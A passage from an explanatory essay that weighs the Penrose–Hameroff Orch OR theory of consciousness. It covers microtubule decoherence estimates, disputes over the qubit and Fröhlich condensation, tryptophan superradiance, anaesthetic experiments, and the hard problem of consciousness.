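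For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, a travelling boundary between tubulins whose charge leans one way and tubulins whose charge leans the other. If the kink is in two places at once, a nearby ion feels a different force in each case and soon carries a record of where the kink is. This takes a time of about

τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (N g q² s),

where a is the distance to the ion, m its mass, kT the thermal energy, N the number of electron-sized charges q in the kink, g the constant in Coulomb's law of electric force, and s the distance between the kink's two positions. With about 1,000 charges and distances of about 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule, the result is 10⁻¹³ seconds. Tegmark counted only the nearest ion and ignored collisions with water, so the true time for such a kink should be shorter.

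Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, object that Orch OR doesn't involve a kink in two places. They make three changes to the calculation:

- The two positions are femtometres apart, as the nuclei are in Orch OR.
- Tubulin acts on the ion as a dipole, a pair of opposite charges whose effects largely cancel at a distance.
- The surrounding water weakens electric forces by a factor of about ten.

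These changes lengthen the time to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. If a gel of the protein actin also surrounds the microtubules and keeps stray ions further away, the time rises to between 10 and 100 milliseconds, which would be enough.

Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, disagree with both sides. They think quantum effects might matter in the brain, but they find Orch OR incompatible with decoherence. Hagan and colleagues had objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions decay faster as the temperature falls, contrary to all experience. Rosa and Faber answer that the formula applies only when the ion's position is well defined compared with its distance. Near absolute zero it isn't, and a different formula applies, but at body temperature Tegmark's approximation holds.

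| Estimate | What is in superposition | Lifetime in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A kink of 1,000 charges, tens of nanometres apart | 10⁻¹³ |
| Rosa and Faber | A microtubule acting on an ion as a charge | 10⁻⁹ |
| Rosa and Faber | A microtubule acting as a dipole | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Hagan and colleagues | A tubulin dipole, femtometres apart | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Hagan and colleagues, with actin gel | The same | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

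Most of the disagreement comes from the separation s. When Rosa and Faber put Tegmark's distances into the dipole formula, they got about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. Hagan and colleagues are right that Tegmark's kink isn't part of Orch OR, but their separation of femtometres is hard to justify for the version that Hameroff and Penrose now defend. In that version, the nuclei move by femtometres because electrons move by about a nanometre, 400,000 times as far. An ion responds to electric charge, so s should be the distance the electrons move. For a single electron displaced by a nanometre and an ion 14 nanometres away, Tegmark's formula gives about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, or 10⁻⁹ with the allowance for water.

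The recalculation also uses the dipole of one tubulin, whereas Orch OR needs 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in a joint superposition, each with ions nearby. A record in any one of these ions destroys the whole superposition. If the ions act independently, Tegmark's approach implies that the lifetime falls with the square root of the number of tubulins, here by a factor of about 140,000. The lifetime of 10⁻⁴ seconds then drops to less than a nanosecond, and the best figure with the gel, a tenth of a second, drops to less than a microsecond.

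Hagan and colleagues suggest that the cell's energy supply could restore quantum order faster than the surroundings destroy it, the way the energy pumped into a laser keeps its light waves in step. Lasers do maintain quantum order at room temperature. But the pump keeps many photons in the same state, whereas Orch OR requires a superposition of two different states to last until gravity collapses it into one.

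Tegmark also argues that isolating part of the brain wouldn't help, because that part would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons, which are constantly decohering. Hameroff and Penrose answer that isolation and communication could alternate about 40 times a second. Their answer is logically consistent, since any quantum computer has to be isolated while it computes but not while someone reads the result. But the brain would have to alternate this way in thousands of neurons at once while they kept receiving signals.

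### What exactly is in superposition

Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues (2013) argue in *The revised Penrose–Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness* that the theory's main problem is that it no longer specifies its qubit, the two-state unit that stores quantum information. In early versions, each tubulin acted as a qubit by switching between two shapes, and a process called Fröhlich condensation kept the switching coherent. The physicist Herbert Fröhlich had proposed in 1968 that energy supplied to a collection of vibrating molecules could gather in a single shared vibration.

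The same researchers tested both ideas in 2009. They concluded that the shape change is an irreversible chemical reaction, so a tubulin can't switch back and forth between the two shapes as the theory required. They also calculated that a Fröhlich condensate would be extremely incoherent, and that even its ordinary, non-quantum effects would appear at room temperature only if parts of the system were hotter than 500 kelvin (about 227 °C). According to *Study Rules Out Fröhlich Condensates in Quantum Consciousness Model* (2009), no amount of mechanical energy could produce a coherent condensate, and the most likely ways to make one would be terahertz radiation or a microwave reactor.

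Hameroff and Penrose accept that driving the shape changes would take far too much energy and produce too much heat, and say that earlier papers and illustrations were unintentionally misleading on this point. They concede less on condensation, objecting that the 2009 simulation reduced a microtubule to a one-dimensional chain and citing a two-dimensional simulation with more favourable results. *Non-linearity, complexity, and quantization concepts in biology* reports that experimental support for Fröhlich condensation has been accumulating in several proteins. But *Hamiltonian Dynamics and Fundamental Phenomena in Biophysics* describes a fully classical version, in which the supplied energy also flows into the slowest collective vibration. Finding the effect in a protein therefore wouldn't show that the protein was in a superposition.

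The 2014 paper offers other candidates for the qubit: the fleeting electric dipoles that make neighbouring molecules attract each other, the magnetism of electron spins, and perhaps nuclear spins. Reimers and colleagues reply that the electric dipoles are fluctuations, not states, so they can't store anything. They also object that the paper doesn't explain how the spins would work as qubits, and that quantum coherence involving electron motion usually lasts between 10 femtoseconds and 30 picoseconds. Even 30 picoseconds is almost a billion times too short for a conscious moment of 25 milliseconds.

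Nuclear spins are the most promising of these candidates because they can stay isolated from their surroundings for a long time. But they do so because they barely affect anything around them, and Penrose's collapse requires a displacement of mass. Hameroff and Penrose themselves write that the effect of spin on the position of nuclei is "less clear" than the effect of moving charge. Orch OR needs a qubit that moves a lot of mass without disturbing its surroundings, and nobody has identified one.

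Hameroff and Penrose's main experimental evidence comes from Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan, which passed alternating current through single microtubules. The microtubules conducted unusually well at certain frequencies, from kilohertz to gigahertz, and conductance increased with length. Hameroff and Penrose interpret a resonance at 10 kilohertz as coherence lasting 10⁻⁴ seconds, but a resonant frequency doesn't show how long quantum coherence lasts. A guitar string resonates at a few hundred hertz without being in a superposition of two positions. To show coherence, an experimenter would have to observe interference in a microtubule.

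### Light, drugs and anaesthesia

Wiest, in *Penrose's theory of consciousness supported by new quantum evidence*, argues that the brain's warmth was never a conclusive objection and that experiments have now weakened it. He adds that every atom in the brain obeys quantum physics, but the effects normally average out, so a quantum theory of consciousness needs coordinated activity among very large numbers of atoms. The introduction to his essay describes the idea as still "fringe".

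One of the new results concerns tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues calculated how more than 100,000 tryptophans in a microtubule would respond together. They predicted superradiance, in which molecules share an excitation and emit light faster than any of them would alone. Faster emission leaves less time for energy to escape as heat, so microtubules should re-emit a larger share of the light they absorb than separate tubulins do. The team measured this increase at ordinary temperatures.

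This shows a collective optical effect that many people would not have expected in a warm protein structure, but it falls far short of what Orch OR requires. The brightest shared states last only hundreds of femtoseconds. The calculation also gives dark states that could take tens of seconds to lose their energy as light, but collisions can scramble these states or drain their energy much sooner. Classical objects can show a similar effect, since a row of ordinary radio antennas can also radiate faster when they oscillate in step. Most importantly, the experiment involved no superposition of displaced masses, which is what gravity is supposed to collapse in Orch OR.

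Aarat Kalra, Gregory Scholes and colleagues had earlier used lasers to excite tryptophan in microtubules and found that the energy spread over 6.6 nanometres, further than standard theory predicted. Two anaesthetics, etomidate and isoflurane, reduced the distance. Defenders of Orch OR find this suggestive because they think anaesthetics remove consciousness by disrupting quantum activity in microtubules. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin, and a drug that binds to a protein may change how energy moves through it even if this has nothing to do with consciousness.

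In 1995 Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland questioned whether microtubules matter for consciousness at all. They pointed out that colchicine, a gout drug that prevents microtubules from reassembling, doesn't make patients unconscious. Penrose and Hameroff answered that colchicine doesn't reach the brain from the blood, and that microtubules in brain neurons don't go through the cycle of disassembly that the drug interrupts. They also noted that animals given colchicine directly in the brain suffer severe cognitive impairment and apparently lose consciousness. Their reply defeats the objection, but the animal experiments don't favour Orch OR over ordinary biology. Neurons use microtubules to carry supplies to their synapses, so losing them should impair the brain whether or not Orch OR is true.

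In 2024 Sana Khan, Wiest and colleagues published a more direct test. They injected male rats with either epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules and does reach the brain, or an inactive solution. The rats then breathed 4% isoflurane, and the researchers timed how long each rat took to lose its righting reflex, the tendency to turn back over when placed on its back. Losing this reflex is a standard sign of unconsciousness in animals. Rats given epothilone B took 69 seconds longer on average. The difference was large compared with the variation between rats, and tolerance from repeated exposure to isoflurane did not explain it.

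The experimenters concluded that isoflurane causes unconsciousness by binding to microtubules, and took this as support for quantum theories. The result does make microtubules a more plausible target for anaesthetics, but stabilising them could also change the transport of proteins to synapses or the behaviour of a neuron's membrane, and either might alter the neuron's sensitivity to isoflurane. Anaesthetics also bind to many proteins. In one study halothane, another anaesthetic gas, bound to tubulin and about three dozen others. Even if microtubules are the main target, the experiment doesn't distinguish a quantum role from a classical one. A stronger test would compare two drugs that affect the structure of microtubules equally but differ in their effect on quantum coherence, but someone would first have to measure that coherence.

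Orch OR has also become harder to test as evidence has come in. In 1998 Hameroff predicted that microtubules in the dendrites of the cortex would mostly have an A-lattice, an arrangement of neighbouring tubulin columns that suits quantum computing. Microtubules from mouse brains turned out to have mainly a different arrangement, the B-lattice. Hameroff and Penrose replied in 2014 that these contain patches of A-lattice, that microtubules might switch between the two, that A-lattices might be rare but sufficient, and that the theory could use B-lattices if necessary. Each reply could be true, but together they leave little in the theory that a study of microtubule structure could refute.

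### Why a collapse should be felt

Even if these difficulties were resolved and experimenters found collapses in neurons, at the predicted times, whenever people were conscious, one could still ask why a collapse should feel like anything. David Chalmers calls this the hard problem of consciousness, and in a 1995 paper he argued that quantum theories face it just as neural theories do. He suspected that quantum theories owe their appeal to a "law of minimization of mystery", by which consciousness and quantum mechanics may have a common source because both are mysterious. Stephen Hawking made the same complaint about Penrose in 1997, but with quantum gravity in place of quantum mechanics. Churchland was harsher, and wrote that pixie dust in the synapses would explain about as much as quantum coherence in microtubules.

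This is an unfair description of Penrose's reasoning. He connects consciousness to collapse through his argument from Gödel's theorem, not on the grounds that both are puzzling. That argument is open to serious objections, but it does provide reasons for the connection. Wiest also answers the charge by pointing to features of consciousness that he thinks call for a quantum explanation.

Still, Penrose's argument concerns what conscious people can *do*. If it succeeded, it would show that collapse helps mathematicians reach conclusions that no computer could, but not why they have experiences when they reach them.

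Hameroff and Penrose answer the hard problem with a separate assumption, that the proto-conscious elements they attach to collapses are irreducible features of space-time at the smallest scale, perhaps as basic as mass, spin or charge. This kind of answer is respectable, since physics doesn't derive electric charge from anything deeper, and Chalmers himself takes seriously the idea that experience is fundamental. But the explanation of consciousness then comes entirely from the assumption. Someone could equally attach an element of experience to each firing of a neuron, and neither general relativity nor the formula ħ/E_G gives a reason to prefer one choice over the other.

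Hagan and colleagues made much the same criticism of Tegmark, who had drawn an observer's possible states as happy and sad faces to illustrate how the observer learns the state of a particle. They replaced the faces with arrows and noted that the mathematics stayed the same, so nothing in the equations suggested that anyone felt anything. They wrote that it isn't enough to label certain parts of a physical system "subjective". Replacing "moment of experience" with "collapse" in Orch OR likewise changes none of its predictions about tubulins, lifetimes and firing neurons.

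If organisation distinguishes a conscious collapse in the brain from a collapse in a speck of dust, then the content of a thought comes from how the brain is organised, as it does in ordinary neural theories. Hameroff and Penrose don't give a rule for which pattern of tubulins would be the sight of red and which would be the sound of a bell.

Quantum theory may help more in explaining the unity of consciousness. Someone watching a red ball bounce sees one object, although different parts of the brain handle its colour, shape and movement. Hagan and colleagues argue that a classical brain is only a collection of local events that an outside observer chooses to treat as a whole. An entangled state, by contrast, is a single whole. This is the best conceptual reason for looking to quantum physics, because it matches a specific feature of experience to a specific feature of the theory. But entanglement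 can't be sufficient for a unified experience, because then Alice's and Bob's electrons would share one while a light-hour apart. It may not be necessary either. The brain might represent colour, shape and movement as belonging to one object without being in a single quantum state, just as it can represent a colour change as happening earlier than the processing that detected it.

Orch OR goes further than most theories of consciousness in linking experience to a measurable quantity. By the formula, conscious moments that come 80 times a second need about twice the gravitational self-energy of moments that come 40 times a second, and so a larger superposition. Hameroff and Penrose cite Tibetan monks whose brain activity during meditation showed a strong rhythm at 80 hertz, and suggest that their experience may have been more intense. But they concede that it is very hard to estimate how much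 of the brain takes part in a perception. Until someone can measure that, or detect a superposition in a living neuron, the link between gravitational self-energy and experience can't be tested.
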